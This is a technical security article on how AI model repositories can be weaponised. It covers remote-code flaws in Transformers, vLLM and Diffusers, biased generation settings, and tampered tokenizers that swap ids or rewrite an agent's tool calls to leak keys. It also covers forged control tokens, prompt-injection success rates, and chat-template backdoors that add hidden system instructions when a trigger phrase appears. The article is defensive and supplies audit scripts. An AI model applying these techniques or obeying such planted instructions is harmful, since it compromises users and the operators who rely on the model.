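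Other inference engines have had the same flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-46432* (2026) reports that LMDeploy 0.12.3 and earlier hardcoded the permission in several loading calls. *CVE-2026-7669*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), explains that if Transformers 5 returned a generic tokenizer, SGLang loaded the tokenizer again with the permission switched on and printed no warning. A publisher could therefore run code through `tokenizer_config.json` even if `config.json` was clean.

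### A check in the wrong place

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Its configuration file, `model_index.json`, names a pipeline, the class that connects a model's parts. A repository can supply its own pipeline in Python, and Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` option to control whether that code runs.

In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026), who both work for the security vendor Zafran, trace three CVEs to one design error. The `download` function fetched the repository and checked it for custom code. A later function imported the pipeline without a check of its own, so the library would run any code that this function found but `download` had missed.

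In CVE-2026-44827, the two functions handled a missing pipeline name differently. If the user hadn't named a custom pipeline, the name was Python's empty value, `None`. The check took this to mean that there was no custom pipeline, but the later function added `.py` to the name and looked for a file called `None.py`. If the repository contained one, Diffusers ran it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-44827*, from the US government's vulnerability database, `model_index.json` could look completely standard, so the odd filename would be the only sign of the attack.

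CVE-2026-45804 arose because Diffusers downloaded and checked the configuration, then downloaded the other files in a separate request. Unless the user had pinned a revision, each request fetched the newest version, so a publisher could change the repository between the two. Zaban and Shani measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds. This makes it impractical to attack one chosen person, but they point out that the owner of a popular model could make the change repeatedly and affect some of the downloads. OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) describes a gap between the check and later loading from a cached folder that can change.

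OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) lists three ways around the check. In the first, the user asked for a pipeline from a second repository, and `download` looked for it among the first repository's files, didn't find it and did not block the load. The other two arose when the user loaded a model from a local folder. Diffusers then never called `download`, so it checked neither a pipeline from another repository nor custom components in the folder itself. In the last case, a careful user who downloaded a model to read its files and then loaded the local copy lost the protection that an ordinary download would have given.

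Zaban and Shani also found a related weakness in Transformers that affects users who have allowed custom code. Some loading functions record the commit of the configuration they checked, but fetch the Python code from the newest commit. Transformers prints a warning about the new file and runs it anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem. Pinning the revision avoids it.

### Configurations with no switch at all

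Some libraries could run code from configuration files without giving users the option of refusing. Unit 42, the research team of the vendor Palo Alto Networks, found this problem in Nvidia's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, which comes from researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three relied on Hydra, a tool maintained by Meta that builds objects from descriptions in configuration files. An entry called `_target_` names what to build. The libraries' developers expected it to name one of their own classes, but Hydra would call any function that Python could import, including functions that run text as code.

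Uni2TS and FlexTok both use safetensors for their weights. But FlexTok could also read its configuration from the metadata in a safetensors file's header and pass it to Hydra, so the weights file itself could contain the attack. A reviewer who sees more than a few routine labels in that metadata should find out which program reads it.

All three libraries now restrict what Hydra may build. NeMo 2.3.2 checks both the name and what it resolves to, because a name that begins with a trusted package can still resolve to a dangerous function. Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face in October 2025, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Unit 42 doesn't say how many of those were vulnerable.

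MLX-LM, a library for running language models on Apple hardware, runs the Python file named in a `model_file` entry in `config.json` and has no equivalent of `trust_remote_code`, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-5843*. Docker Desktop used MLX-LM on macOS without a sandbox, so any container on its network could run code on the host by requesting a malicious model.

### Why the option keeps failing

Each function has to pass `trust_remote_code` to the next until it reaches the code that does the importing. Loading a modern model can involve separate calls for the configuration, the tokenizer, an image encoder and a kernel. The user's refusal to allow remote code has no effect if one function in the chain omits the value, replaces it or imports something without checking it.

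Diffusers 0.38.0 moves the check to the point where the library loads a module, which is better because a new loading route can't bypass the check by accident. This would also have stopped vLLM's `auto_map` flaw. It wouldn't have helped with LightGlue, where the attacker's file supplied the permission, or with engines that hardcoded it as `True`. Those cases need a separate rule that only the user can grant permission.

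The versions below are the ones to look for when upgrading.

| Software | Flaw | Affected versions | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | CVE-2026-4372 | All before 5.3.0, or only 4.56.0 to 5.2.x with `kernels` (sources differ) | 5.3.0 |
| Transformers | CVE-2026-5241 | All before 5.5.0, or only 5.2.0 (sources differ) | 5.5.0 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-22807 | 0.10.1 until 0.14.0 | 0.14.0 |
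| vLLM | CVE-2026-27893 | 0.10.1 until 0.18.0 | 0.18.0 |
| Diffusers | CVE-2026-44513, CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| Docker Desktop on macOS | CVE-2026-5843 | 4.56.0 until 4.71.0 | 4.71.0 |

None of these accounts reports an attacker using the flaws against real users. The official LightGlue record lists only a proof of concept, and Unit 42 had seen no malicious files exploiting the Hydra flaws as of December 2025. Zaban and Shani compare their findings to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but that attack used a malicious dataset, not a model. Leaving `trust_remote_code` off is therefore still worthwhile, because it blocks ordinary custom code and forces an attacker to find a bug. But it shouldn't be the only protection when loading an unknown repository on a machine that stores passwords.

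### Settings that change the output

A configuration file can also alter a model's answers without running any code. When Transformers loads a model that generates text, it reads `generation_config.json` if the repository has one, even without `trust_remote_code`. The `generate` method then uses every setting in the file that the caller hasn't overridden, so a program that sets only the temperature still gets the publisher's values for the file's other settings. vLLM's server also applies the file by default, though only for certain sampling settings, and the option `--generation-config vllm` turns this off.

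These are the fields that deserve attention in Transformers:

| Field | Effect | Ordinary use | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| `suppress_tokens` | Makes the listed tokens impossible | Keeping unwanted symbols out of speech transcripts | Removing words that the model needs for a warning or refusal |
| `sequence_bias` | Raises or lowers the score of a token or a sequence of tokens | Discouraging a word | Promoting a brand |
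| `forced_bos_token_id` | Fixes the first output token, mainly in translation models | Choosing the target language | Switching the language |
| `forced_eos_token_id` | Fixes the last token when the output reaches its length limit | Ending the text properly | Adding a misleading last token |
| `eos_token_id` | Lists the tokens that end an answer | Stopping at the end of a turn | Cutting answers short, or letting them run on |
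| `do_sample`, `temperature`, `top_p`, `top_k` | Control how much randomness the output has | The developer's recommended defaults | Making answers erratic |

For instance, if a repackager deleted id 106, Gemma 4's end-of-turn marker, from the list of stop tokens, the model might finish its answer and then write the user's next message. The deletion would more likely be a mistake than an attack.

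A bias is harder to notice. If $z_i$ is the network's raw score, or logit, for token $i$ and $b_i$ is the bias, the probability of that token is:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i+b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+b_j}}$$

Suppose a company uses a model to review code, and the model is about to write either "safe" or "unsafe". Assume each word is a single token and no other token is likely. The logit is 1 for "safe" and 3 for "unsafe", so without a bias the probability of "unsafe" is $e^3/(e^1+e^3)$, or about 88%. If the publisher adds a bias of 4 to "safe", its logit becomes 5 and the probability of "unsafe" drops to about 12%. The bias multiplies the odds of "safe" by $e^4$, or about 55, without changing the weights or the prompt. Turning off random sampling doesn't help, because "safe" now has the higher logit.

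If "safe" had the invented id 4521, the entry in the file would look like this:

```json
"sequence_bias": [[[4521], 4.0]]
```

The word itself doesn't appear, so a reviewer has to look up the number in the tokenizer.

Biasing token scores is a fairly clumsy way to hide behaviour. A bias on a single token applies to every sentence the model writes, so a large one will probably put the token in places where it makes no sense, and ordinary testing may reveal it. A bias on a longer sequence is more selective because it raises the last token's score only when the text so far ends with the sequence's earlier tokens. It could make a company's name more likely after a particular phrase, but it can't respond to the meaning of a question or add instructions, as a chat template can.

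The studies of public repositories by Siddiq and colleagues and by Ding, Fu and colleagues (*A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, 2025) document no case of someone abusing `generation_config.json` in this way. This is weak evidence that such abuse is rare, because their tools searched for risky code, file paths, web addresses and repository names. Those searches would have missed a bias, which is just a pair of numbers.

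### Inspecting the configuration

The reviewer should update the loading software first. A dangerous field that the review misses will then do less harm, and a local copy of a Diffusers model will get the check that older versions of the software skipped.

The next step is to download the repository as plain files at a pinned revision and read the JSON without loading the model. `AutoConfig.from_pretrained` is not suitable for this, because it is one of the functions that the LightGlue flaw exploited. Python's ordinary JSON reader is enough, and a few more lines can compare the file's keys with the ones that Transformers defines for the architecture:

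```python
import json
from transformers import AutoConfig

with open("config.json") as f:
    config = json.load(f)

native = AutoConfig.for_model(config["model_type"]).to_dict()
print(sorted(set(config) - set(native)))
```

The `for_model` call builds the library's default configuration and takes only the architecture's name from the repository. For the malicious file that Pluto Security describes, the list should include `_attn_implementation_internal`, because Transformers leaves that field out of the configurations it writes. If the call fails because the library doesn't support the architecture, the model probably depends on custom code.

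Most unfamiliar keys are harmless leftovers from other versions or training tools, and a quantized model will normally have a `quantization_config`. The script checks only top-level keys, so the reviewer should repeat the comparison for any nested configuration, such as one for an image encoder. The script can also miss dangerous keys that the native class recognises. For example, LightGlue's own code read `trust_remote_code` from the file, so the script might not have listed that key. The reviewer should therefore search every JSON and YAML file for `trust_remote_code`, `auto_map`, `_target_` and `model_file`.

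#### References to other repositories

Searching for known key names will miss a future flaw that involves a different key. An attacker who wants to load code from elsewhere still has to specify its location, so it also makes sense to search the values for web addresses, file paths and anything of the form `owner/name`. For each one, the reviewer should check whether the loader uses it and, if so, inspect that repository too, at a fixed commit. That repository may refer to another, so the reviewer should repeat the process until there are no new references.

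Most references will be harmless. Ding and colleagues collected the names of 150,000 Hugging Face repositories and flagged 35,761 because the `_name_or_path` field didn't match the repository's name. They then used a tool based on a language model to examine 1,000 of all the repositories their rules had flagged, including those flagged for suspicious paths or web addresses. The tool and a manual check cleared 998 of them.

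This is roughly to be expected, because Transformers has long used `_name_or_path` to record where it loaded a model from. In a fine-tuned model, the field often contains the base model's name. It matters only if a program fetches files from that location.

The remaining two repositories were both called `RagRetriever` and referred to unknown repositories. Ding and colleagues describe both as potential risks but don't show that either ran malicious code. One belonged to an account named HuggingWorm, which suggests a security researcher's demonstration more than a real attack. But they note that a retrieval module in Transformers contained a call to `pickle.load`, so a configuration could be dangerous if it pointed that module to a malicious file.

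#### Comparing with upstream

For a repackaged model, the reviewer should compare the parsed values, not the raw text, with the upstream version, since key order and spacing don't matter. Conversion routinely changes the number format or library version, but it doesn't routinely add a reference to another repository, a token bias or a list of suppressed tokens.

The reviewer should look up every token id in `generation_config.json` in the release's own tokenizer, even if the number matches upstream, because a repackager could have changed the tokenizer instead. Once the model is loaded in isolation, printing `model.generation_config` shows the settings that Transformers will use. With random sampling off, the reviewer can also generate a few answers with the publisher's other settings and again with a plain configuration that sets only the correct stop tokens. If the answers differ, some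 setting in the file is responsible, and removing the settings one at a time will show which.

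## Tokenizer files

The tokenizer determines which tokens the ids in `generation_config.json` refer to, and a repackager can change that mapping. If id 3499 stood for "allow" during training, the network will still treat it as "allow" even if the tokenizer file now assigns it to another word. Someone who edits the file can therefore give the network a different sentence from the one the user typed, or show the user a different answer from the one the network produced.

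The edit takes little skill because `tokenizer.json` is plain text. It can also spread to derived models, because developers who fine-tune a model usually leave its tokenizer unchanged. Hundreds of derived models may share one tokenizer, according to NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*.

### From text to ids and back

`tokenizer.json` has an entry for each processing stage. Text passes through the normalizer, the pre-tokenizer, the model and the post-processor, in that order, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*. "Model" here means the vocabulary and the algorithm that splits words, not the neural network. The decoder converts the ids that the network generates back into text.

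| Entry | Ordinary job | What a changed entry could do |
|---|---|---|
| `normalizer` | Cleans up the raw text, for example by lowercasing it | Replace a word before the network reads it |
| `pre_tokenizer` | Splits the text into chunks, usually words, that no token may cross | Delete characters or split words in odd places, so that the network reads a garbled prompt |
| `model` | Holds the vocabulary and usually a list of merges, which together turn each chunk into ids | Give the network another word's id, show the user another word, or make every prompt longer |
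| `added_tokens` | Lists strings, such as turn markers, that the tokenizer recognises whole before it splits any words | Make an ordinary phrase act as a turn marker, or reduce a real marker to ordinary text |
| `post_processor` | Adds special tokens around the text, such as one that marks its start | Add unwanted tokens to every prompt, or omit one that the network expects |
| `decoder` | Joins the tokens' strings into readable text | Rewrite the answer after the network has finished it |

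The simplest way to change a word is a `Replace` rule, which substitutes one string for another. Hugging Face's *Components* has an example that turns "banana" into "benene". Replace rules also have ordinary uses. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) shows that Google's Gemma 3 has one in its normalizer and another in its decoder. These probably turn spaces into a visible character and back. An attacker could use a similar pair to turn "deny" into "allow" in the normalizer and "allow" back into "deny" in the decoder. The vocabulary would still match upstream exactly.

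The post-processor stores each special token it adds as a list of token ids. The list normally has one id, so a long list could encode a hidden instruction. Such an instruction may have no effect on a chat model, because the chat template already supplies the special tokens and programs commonly tokenize the rendered prompt with `add_special_tokens=False`.

### Swapping ids and changing strings

Here is a toy vocabulary of six tokens, along with two altered versions of it.

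| Id | Upstream | "Allow" and "deny" swapped | String for id 4 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | allow | deny | allow |
| 1 | deny | allow | deny |
| 2 | all | all | all |
| 3 | guests | guests | guests |
| 4 | staff | staff | visitors |
| 5 | tonight | tonight | tonight |

The upstream vocabulary encodes "deny all guests tonight" as [1, 2, 3, 5]. After the swap, the same text becomes [0, 2, 3, 5], which the network was trained to treat as "allow all guests tonight". NVIDIA calls this an encoding attack.

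In the last column, the attacker has changed only the string for id 4. Suppose the network outputs [0, 2, 4, 5], meaning "allow all staff tonight". The user, or a program that controls the doors, receives "allow all visitors tonight". This is a decoding attack, in which the network outputs the same ids as it would with the original file.

A common way to test a tokenizer is to encode some text, decode the result and check that the text comes back, or decode(encode(*s*)) = *s*. Both altered versions can pass. The swapped vocabulary turns "deny all guests tonight" into [0, 2, 3, 5] and then turns those ids back into "deny all guests tonight". The same is true of any reshuffling of ids. Let $E$ and $D$ be the original encoder and decoder, and let $\pi$ be the reshuffling. The altered encoder is $E'(s)=\pi(E(s))$, the altered decoder is $D'(x)=D(\pi^{-1}(x))$, and so:

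$$D'(E'(s)) = D(\pi^{-1}(\pi(E(s)))) = D(E(s)) = s$$

The reshuffling cancels out in the test. It doesn't cancel out for the network, which receives $\pi(E(s))$.

With the changed string, "allow all visitors tonight" becomes [0, 2, 4, 5] and also decodes to the original text. A sentence containing "staff" would fail, because the toy vocabulary no longer has an id for that word. A real tokenizer would usually split "staff" into smaller pieces and reassemble it correctly. Single characters are an exception, since they may have no smaller pieces.

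Asking the model to repeat its instructions may not reveal the swap either, because the network would repeat id 0 and the tokenizer would display it as "deny". The error shows up when the network acts on that id, for instance by letting a guest in.

NVIDIA's own example uses the tokenizer of BERT, an older language model from Google, in which "deny" has id 9772 and "allow" has id 3499. NVIDIA changed the id of "deny" to 3499, so when a user typed "deny all unauthorized users", the model received the id for "allow" in place of "deny". Because the two strings now share an id, the tokenizer may decode it as either, which gives a round-trip test some chance of detecting the change. Many newer tokenizers have separate tokens for "deny" with and without a space before it, and often for "Deny" too, so an attacker has to change all of them to catch every use of the word.

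Better tests use a reference from outside the suspect file. Comparing the complete id-to-string table with the upstream one reveals both changes above. The reviewer can also decode a list of ids with the upstream tokenizer and check that the release produces the same text. The swapped vocabulary would turn [1, 2, 3, 5] into "allow all guests tonight" and fail. This test also covers the decoder, which comparing vocabularies does not. To cover the normalizer and pre-tokenizer, the reviewer should encode a set of trusted sentences with both tokenizers and compare the ids.

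### Demonstrations on Phi-4

Decoding attacks are most dangerous for agents, which are models that act by writing tool calls. (A tool call is structured text that asks a program to do something, such as run a command.) Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, a post from the security vendor HiddenLayer, demonstrates three attacks on Microsoft's Phi-4. Each changes the string for one id:

- The token `://` gained the address of a proxy server, so every web address that the model wrote led through the attacker's machine.
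- The token for a command that lists files became a command that deletes a file of secrets.
- The closing bracket at the end of each list of tool calls gained an extra call. In one version, this sent the machine's environment variables, including access keys, to the attacker.

Divyanshu gives no success rates, and the worked examples all come from one model. A success rate for the substitution itself would add little, because the new string appears whenever the network outputs that id. It would be more useful to know how often the altered text still works as a tool call and how often someone notices. Closing brackets also appear in ordinary lists and code, where an extra tool call would look very odd.

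The model may also detect the extra call, since agents usually add tool calls and their results to the prompt. In the demonstration with the access keys, the attacker's server returned an instruction never to mention the call.

Divyanshu says the attack works on GGUF files, and on safetensors and ONNX releases because both can use `tokenizer.json`. Holmes (2026), writing for the security firm ControlPlane, says in *Tampered Tokenizers* that no public scanner covered this kind of attack in May 2026. Holmes attributes the claim to HiddenLayer, so this isn't independent confirmation. The claim is plausible, though, because the altered file contains only text and looks like any other tokenizer.

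### What the merges reveal

Many language models split words using byte pair encoding (BPE). The tokenizer starts with single characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to an ordered list of pairs, called merges. With the merges "d e", "n y" and "de ny", it builds "deny" in three steps.

Hugging Face's tokenizer library checks these merges against the vocabulary when it loads a BPE tokenizer. In the Docs.rs source code for *tokenizers 0.22.2*, both parts of every merge, and the string they form, must be in the vocabulary, or loading stops with an error that names the missing string. If an attacker renames "deny" and changes nothing else, the tokenizer won't load, because the merge "de ny" forms a token that no longer exists.

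This is hard to reconcile with HiddenLayer's description of its attacks as single string replacements, because Phi-4 has a BPE tokenizer. The demonstrations presumably also involved another edit, or loaded the file in a way that skips the check. The attack is still plausible, but it probably leaves more traces than HiddenLayer's post describes.

The string in the error message is a good clue to what someone renamed, although a damaged or badly converted file can cause the same error. An attacker can avoid the error by deleting the merges involved, but the merge list will then be shorter than upstream's, and the vocabulary will contain a string that no merge can form. Some genuine tokenizers also have such strings, because the `ignore_merges` option lets the library look up a whole chunk in the vocabulary before it tries any merges. A reviewer should therefore look for differences from upstream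 rather than treat every such string as a sign of tampering.

Checking that merges are consistent does not detect swapped ids. The file lists merges as strings and the library looks up their ids later, so swapping the ids of "allow" and "deny" passes the check. The library doesn't check for duplicate ids either. It builds its decoding table by inverting the vocabulary, so if two strings share an id, only one of them ends up in the table. Any id with two different strings therefore needs an explanation.

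#### Altered merges and cost

Removing merges splits prompts into more tokens, even if every string keeps its id. In *When Tokenizers Drift*, published by the security vendor Trend Micro, Verma and Zhang altered the merges of GPT-2 and four other small models. When they encoded the same text with the altered tokenizers, the number of tokens per character rose by 100% to 128%, and tokenization took 8% to 40% longer at the 95th percentile.

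For English text in GPT-2, tokens per character rose from 0.321 to 0.681. A context window of 4,000 tokens, the most the model can read at once, then holds about 5,900 characters instead of 12,500. At $8 per million tokens, the input for a thousand requests of 1,500 characters each would cost $8.17 instead of $3.85.

Verma and Zhang write that Chinese and Hindi had larger percentage increases than English, but this holds only for Chinese. Their figures work out to increases of 114% for Chinese, 112% for English and 75% for Hindi. They also claim that the model answers normally, but they didn't measure answer quality. A model that receives words in fragments it rarely saw during training will probably do worse.

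One recommended check is to keep test sentences in several languages and investigate if their average number of tokens per character changes by more than 10% to 15%. This takes little time and would detect large-scale removal of merges. It would miss a swap, which leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

Verma and Zhang also altered the normalizer in a copy of the TinyLlama repository. In their demonstration, a "yes" in a customer support chat led to the download of a harmless file used to test antivirus software. The download depended on an agent that ran any reply resembling a command, which is unsafe with any tokenizer.

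### Tokens that become harmful in another model

A token can also do nothing in its original release and cause trouble only after someone copies it into another model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, 2026) built such tokens to attack tokenizer transplant, a technique for combining models with different vocabularies.

A model can't use a token from another vocabulary until its embedding layer has a row of numbers for it, and tokenizer transplant creates the missing rows without any training. The model that supplies the tokens is the donor, and the one that receives them is the base. For each token that only the donor has, a tool such as mergekit approximates the token's row as a weighted sum of the rows for tokens that both models share. It then uses the same coefficients with the base's rows:

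$$x_d \approx \sum_j \beta_j\,a_j^{(d)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat{x}_b = \sum_j \beta_j\,a_j^{(b)}$$

Here $x_d$ is the token's row in the donor and $\hat{x}_b$ is its new row in the base. Each shared token $j$ has row $a_j^{(d)}$ in the donor, row $a_j^{(b)}$ in the base, and coefficient $\beta_j$.

The same coefficients can produce very different results in the two models. Suppose that two shared tokens have almost identical rows in the donor but quite different rows in the base. With coefficients of 5 and −5, the two rows nearly cancel out in the donor and add up to something large in the base. Liu and colleagues search for useful coefficients by minimising this quantity:

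$$\|\hat{x}_b-\mu\|^2 + \lambda\,\|U x_d\|^2 + \rho R$$

In the first term, $\mu$ is the base's average internal state just before it outputs a token. A token scores highly when its row points in the same direction as the model's internal state at that point, so a row close to $\mu$ will score well in most contexts. The second term keeps the token's score low in the donor, because $U$ contains the main directions in which the donor's states vary. $R$ limits the size of the numbers, and $\lambda$ and $\rho$ set the balance between the terms. The attacker adds one token to the donor, with a row designed for a particular base, and doesn't train either model.

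#### How well it works

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on all 20 possible pairs of donor and base among five small models. They counted how many answers contained the planted token, using three sets of 256 prompts. In 10 of the pairs, the token appeared in at least half of the base's answers to one or more sets, but in no more than 5% of the donor's answers to any set.

A 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 donor did better against 13 other base models, with a separate row planted for each. For 8 of the 13, the token appeared in more than 99% of answers on average. It appeared in at most 3% of the donor's own answers to any set of prompts.

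The attacker chooses the token's string. In one pair, the base wrote only the planted token. In milder examples, an insult appeared in the middle of a maths solution, or a tag appeared at the end of an otherwise normal answer. Fine-tuning the base afterwards suppressed the token mainly on prompts similar to the fine-tuning data. When the model continued Wikipedia text, the token's rate of appearance stayed above 87%. Merging the base with a clean model left the planted row in place.

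#### Why comparing files is not enough

If the donor has an upstream version, comparing their files will show one extra token and one extra row. The comparison won't show that they are dangerous, because the string can look like any other added token, the row's numbers look ordinary beside the others, and the donor behaves normally in tests. Magikarp, a tool that searches for badly trained tokens, missed the planted token in all 20 pairs.

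The harmful row doesn't exist until the transplant creates it, so the test has to be run on the combined model. The project page for *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) recommends auditing new rows after the transplant. A developer could leave out any donor tokens that the base model doesn't need, generate a few hundred varied answers and count how often each new token appears. People who use the donor model on its own are not exposed to this attack.

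### Control tokens that users can type

Even the original developer's unaltered tokenizer can leave a model open to forged messages. The chat template marks messages and tool results with control tokens, which have reserved ids and publicly known strings. If someone types one of these strings in a message, or hides one in a web page that the model will read, the tokenizer normally converts it to the same id as the template's own marker. The text after it can then pass for a new message from someone else.

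*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested 256 chat tokenizers from the most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public hub. All of them turned typed control strings into reserved ids. The usual remedy is the `split_special_tokens` option, which treats these strings as ordinary text, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained vulnerable with it on. The option covers only tokens that the release marks as special, and many releases don't mark the ones around tool calls and reasoning. With the option on, 84.7% of Qwen's tokenizers were still vulnerable, while none of those from Meta, Google and OpenAI were.

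A reviewer should check these marks because each is just a true-or-false field, `special`, in the `added_tokens` entry. A repackager could set it to false for a turn marker without changing any id or string, leaving that marker open to forgery even when users turn the option on.

#### Encoding messages without control tokens

As a defence, Yang and colleagues propose copying the tokenizer and emptying the copy's table of added tokens. The copy encodes users' messages and documents, so no text in them can produce a control id, while the program writes the template's own markers directly as ids. The model also receives every character of the message, whereas a filter would delete or alter anything that resembled a marker.

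This doesn't stop prompt injection, the wider problem of instructions hidden in text the model reads. In tests on five models with a system prompt that only described the task, a forged user message succeeded 99.9% of the time without the defence and 92.8% with it. A forged message with misspelled markers, which produce no control ids, succeeded 93.0% of the time, so the models were mostly responding to text that looked like the start of a new message.

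The defence did much more when the system prompt also told the model to treat the user's message as data:

| Attack and model | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged user message, Llama 3.1 8B | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Forged user message, Ministral 3 8B | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Forged tool result, Qwen3.8 27B | 53.4% | 0.7% |

The defence can also help attackers. With the plain system prompt, it raised the success rate of forged system messages from 46.9% to 68.0%. Yang and colleagues want their method to become the default. That seems sensible for agents that read tool results, but anyone adopting it should first test it with their own model and system prompt.

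### Inspecting the tokenizer

The first thing to establish is which tokenizer will run. `tokenizer_config.json` can point to a custom Python class, which needs the same review as other custom code. The reviewer then needs a trusted copy of the upstream files. This script compares two copies of `tokenizer.json` as plain data, without loading either tokenizer:

```python
import json

def read(path):
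    with open(path, encoding="utf-8") as f:
        return json.load(f)

def table(t):
    pairs = {(i, s) for s, i in t["model"]["vocab"].items()}
    return pairs | {(a["id"], a["content"]) for a in t["added_tokens"]}

release = read("release/tokenizer.json")
upstream = read("upstream/tokenizer.json")

for part in ["normalizer", "pre_tokenizer", "post_processor", "decoder"]:
    if release.get(part) != upstream.get(part):
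        print("different:", part)

for token_id, text in sorted(table(release) ^ table(upstream)):
    print(token_id, ascii(text))
```

A renamed token appears as two lines with the same id, and a swap appears as four lines. The `ascii` function makes lookalike and invisible characters visible. The script works for BPE vocabularies but needs a small change for Unigram, another splitting algorithm, which stores its vocabulary as a list. It also leaves some things out, so the reviewer should:

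- compare the merges, in order, and settings such as `ignore_merges`
- compare the `special` field of every added token
- look for ids with two different strings, and for long strings that contain commands, web addresses or JSON
- compare the special tokens in `tokenizer_config.json`
- load the tokenizer in isolation, decode the trusted list of ids and encode the trusted sentences, in every language that matters to the users
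- hash the tokenizer files each time the model starts, because NVIDIA points out that an attacker can direct the loader to a different cache
- log token ids as well as text, because after an encoding attack the text log would still contain the user's "deny"

Loading the tokenizer matters because the components that run may differ from those in the file. In version 5 of Transformers, tokenizer classes define much of the pipeline. According to a package description on PyPI, the library's `LlamaTokenizer` class builds its own pre-tokenizer, which drops the space before every word for Llama 3-style models. The token ids will then differ from the expected ones, even if nobody has tampered with the release.

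#### Differences with innocent causes

Repackagers often add a padding token, which fills out short texts when a model processes several at once. Some releases have none, and others pad with the end-of-text token, which can cause errors in training. A new padding token normally gets an unused id and doesn't affect existing entries. If an existing id has a different string from the original, a plain conversion is unlikely to be the cause.

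Two tokenizer files can list the same merges in different formats. Transformers 4.45 introduced a format that allows spaces inside merges, and conversion code from ggml-org, the project behind the inference engine llama.cpp, turns it back into the older format. The reviewer should therefore compare the merge pairs rather than the text of the files.

The `clean_up_tokenization_spaces` setting, which can be set outside `tokenizer.json`, also changes decoded text by removing spaces before punctuation. A correction to Transformers, recorded in SemanticDiff's *fix*, turned it off in the Llama 3 converter because it was silently corrupting output. Missing spaces are a common sign of this setting, but the setting can't explain a changed word or command.

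#### GGUF token fields

In `tokenizer.ggml.tokens`, a string's position in the list is its id, so two swapped words will have changed places. The reviewer should compare these fields too:

| Field | What to check |
|---|---|
| `tokenizer.ggml.token_type` | Whether turn markers still have type 3 (control) and ordinary words type 1 (normal) |
| `tokenizer.ggml.scores` | Whether the scores match upstream, in tokenizers that use them to choose how to split words |
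| `tokenizer.ggml.merges` | Whether the pairs and their order match upstream |
| `tokenizer.ggml.added_tokens` | Whether every addition has a purpose |
| `tokenizer.ggml.bos_token_id`, `tokenizer.ggml.eos_token_id` and similar | Whether each id leads to the right marker |

If the file also has a full copy of the tokenizer under `tokenizer.huggingface.json`, one program may read that copy while another reads the separate fields, so the reviewer has to check both. ggml warns that llama.cpp's tokenizer may be less accurate than the original, so even a faithful conversion can produce slightly different ids. If the stored fields match upstream and only the encoded ids differ, the engine is the more likely cause.

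## How a chat template can carry hidden instructions

The chat template determines the contents of the rendered prompt that the tokenizer processes. Someone who repackages a model and changes only the template can therefore give the model an instruction that neither the user nor the application wrote, even though the weights, configuration and tokenizer all match the upstream release.

### How a template builds the prompt

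Here is a minimal, harmless template, adapted from an example in Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template*:

```jinja
{%- for message in messages %}
{{- 'BEGIN ' + message['role'] + ' ' + message['content'] + ' END ' }}
{%- endfor %}
{%- if add_generation_prompt %}
{{- 'BEGIN assistant ' }}
{%- endif %}
```

The words `BEGIN` and `END` are invented. A real template would have the model's control tokens there.

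Suppose an application sends two messages. The first has the role `system` and the content "Answer in one sentence." The second has the role `user` and the content "What is the capital of Australia?" The rendered prompt is a single piece of text:

```text
BEGIN system Answer in one sentence. END BEGIN user What is the capital of Australia? END BEGIN assistant
```

The `for` line loops through the messages in order. For each message, the line in double braces writes a marker, the role, the content and another marker. When the application is requesting a reply, `add_generation_prompt` is true and the `if` block adds a marker that opens the model's turn. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

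A template can read the following information. The last column gives possible misuses, most of which nobody has demonstrated.

| Input | Ordinary use | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| `messages`, with the role and content of each one | Formatting the conversation | Looking for a trigger, or leaving out a message |
| `tools`, the list of tools that the model may call | Describing the tools to the model | Acting only when the model can run commands |
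| Special tokens, such as `bos_token` | Marking the start of the text | Making added text look like a separate message |
| Any other value that the application passes | Turning reasoning on or off | Acting only in one kind of application |
| `strftime_now`, a function that returns the date and time | Telling the model today's date | Staying inactive until a certain day |

Transformers provides the date function, but other software that renders templates may not. A template in a properly sandboxed engine can't open files or connect to the internet, and it never has access to the weights. It can influence the answer only by changing the prompt.

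### Why the model follows the added text

Developers train chat models on conversations in the template's format, usually with the system message at the start. The model learns to treat text between the system markers as instructions for how to behave. When it runs, it receives one sequence of token ids, which doesn't show whether each came from the application or the template. If the template adds a second system message with the correct control tokens, the model cannot distinguish it from a genuine one.

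The defence by Yang and colleagues described earlier keeps control ids out of users' messages, but it doesn't help here because it relies on the template to write the markers, and in this attack the template itself is malicious.

In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same hidden instruction in either the system message or the user's message and ran both versions on Llama 3.1 70B. The instruction was more effective in the system message in all five tasks.

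A template can also add text after the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model will then continue as though it had written that text itself. Hugging Face documents this technique, called prefilling, as a way to get answers in a fixed format such as JSON. Unexplained text in that position is as suspicious as an extra system message.

### A backdoor that leaves ordinary prompts unchanged

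Fogel and colleagues define the altered template $T'$ like this:

$$T'(m)=\begin{cases}\text{prepend}(\pi,\,T(m)) & \text{if } \tau \text{ occurs in } m_u\\ T(m) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the conversation, $m_u$ is the user's latest message, and $T(m)$ is the prompt that the original template would render. The trigger phrase is $\tau$ and the hidden instruction is $\pi$. The modified template searches the latest message for the trigger phrase, ignoring case. If it finds the phrase, it adds the hidden instruction as a system message ahead of the application's own. Otherwise it produces the same text as the original.

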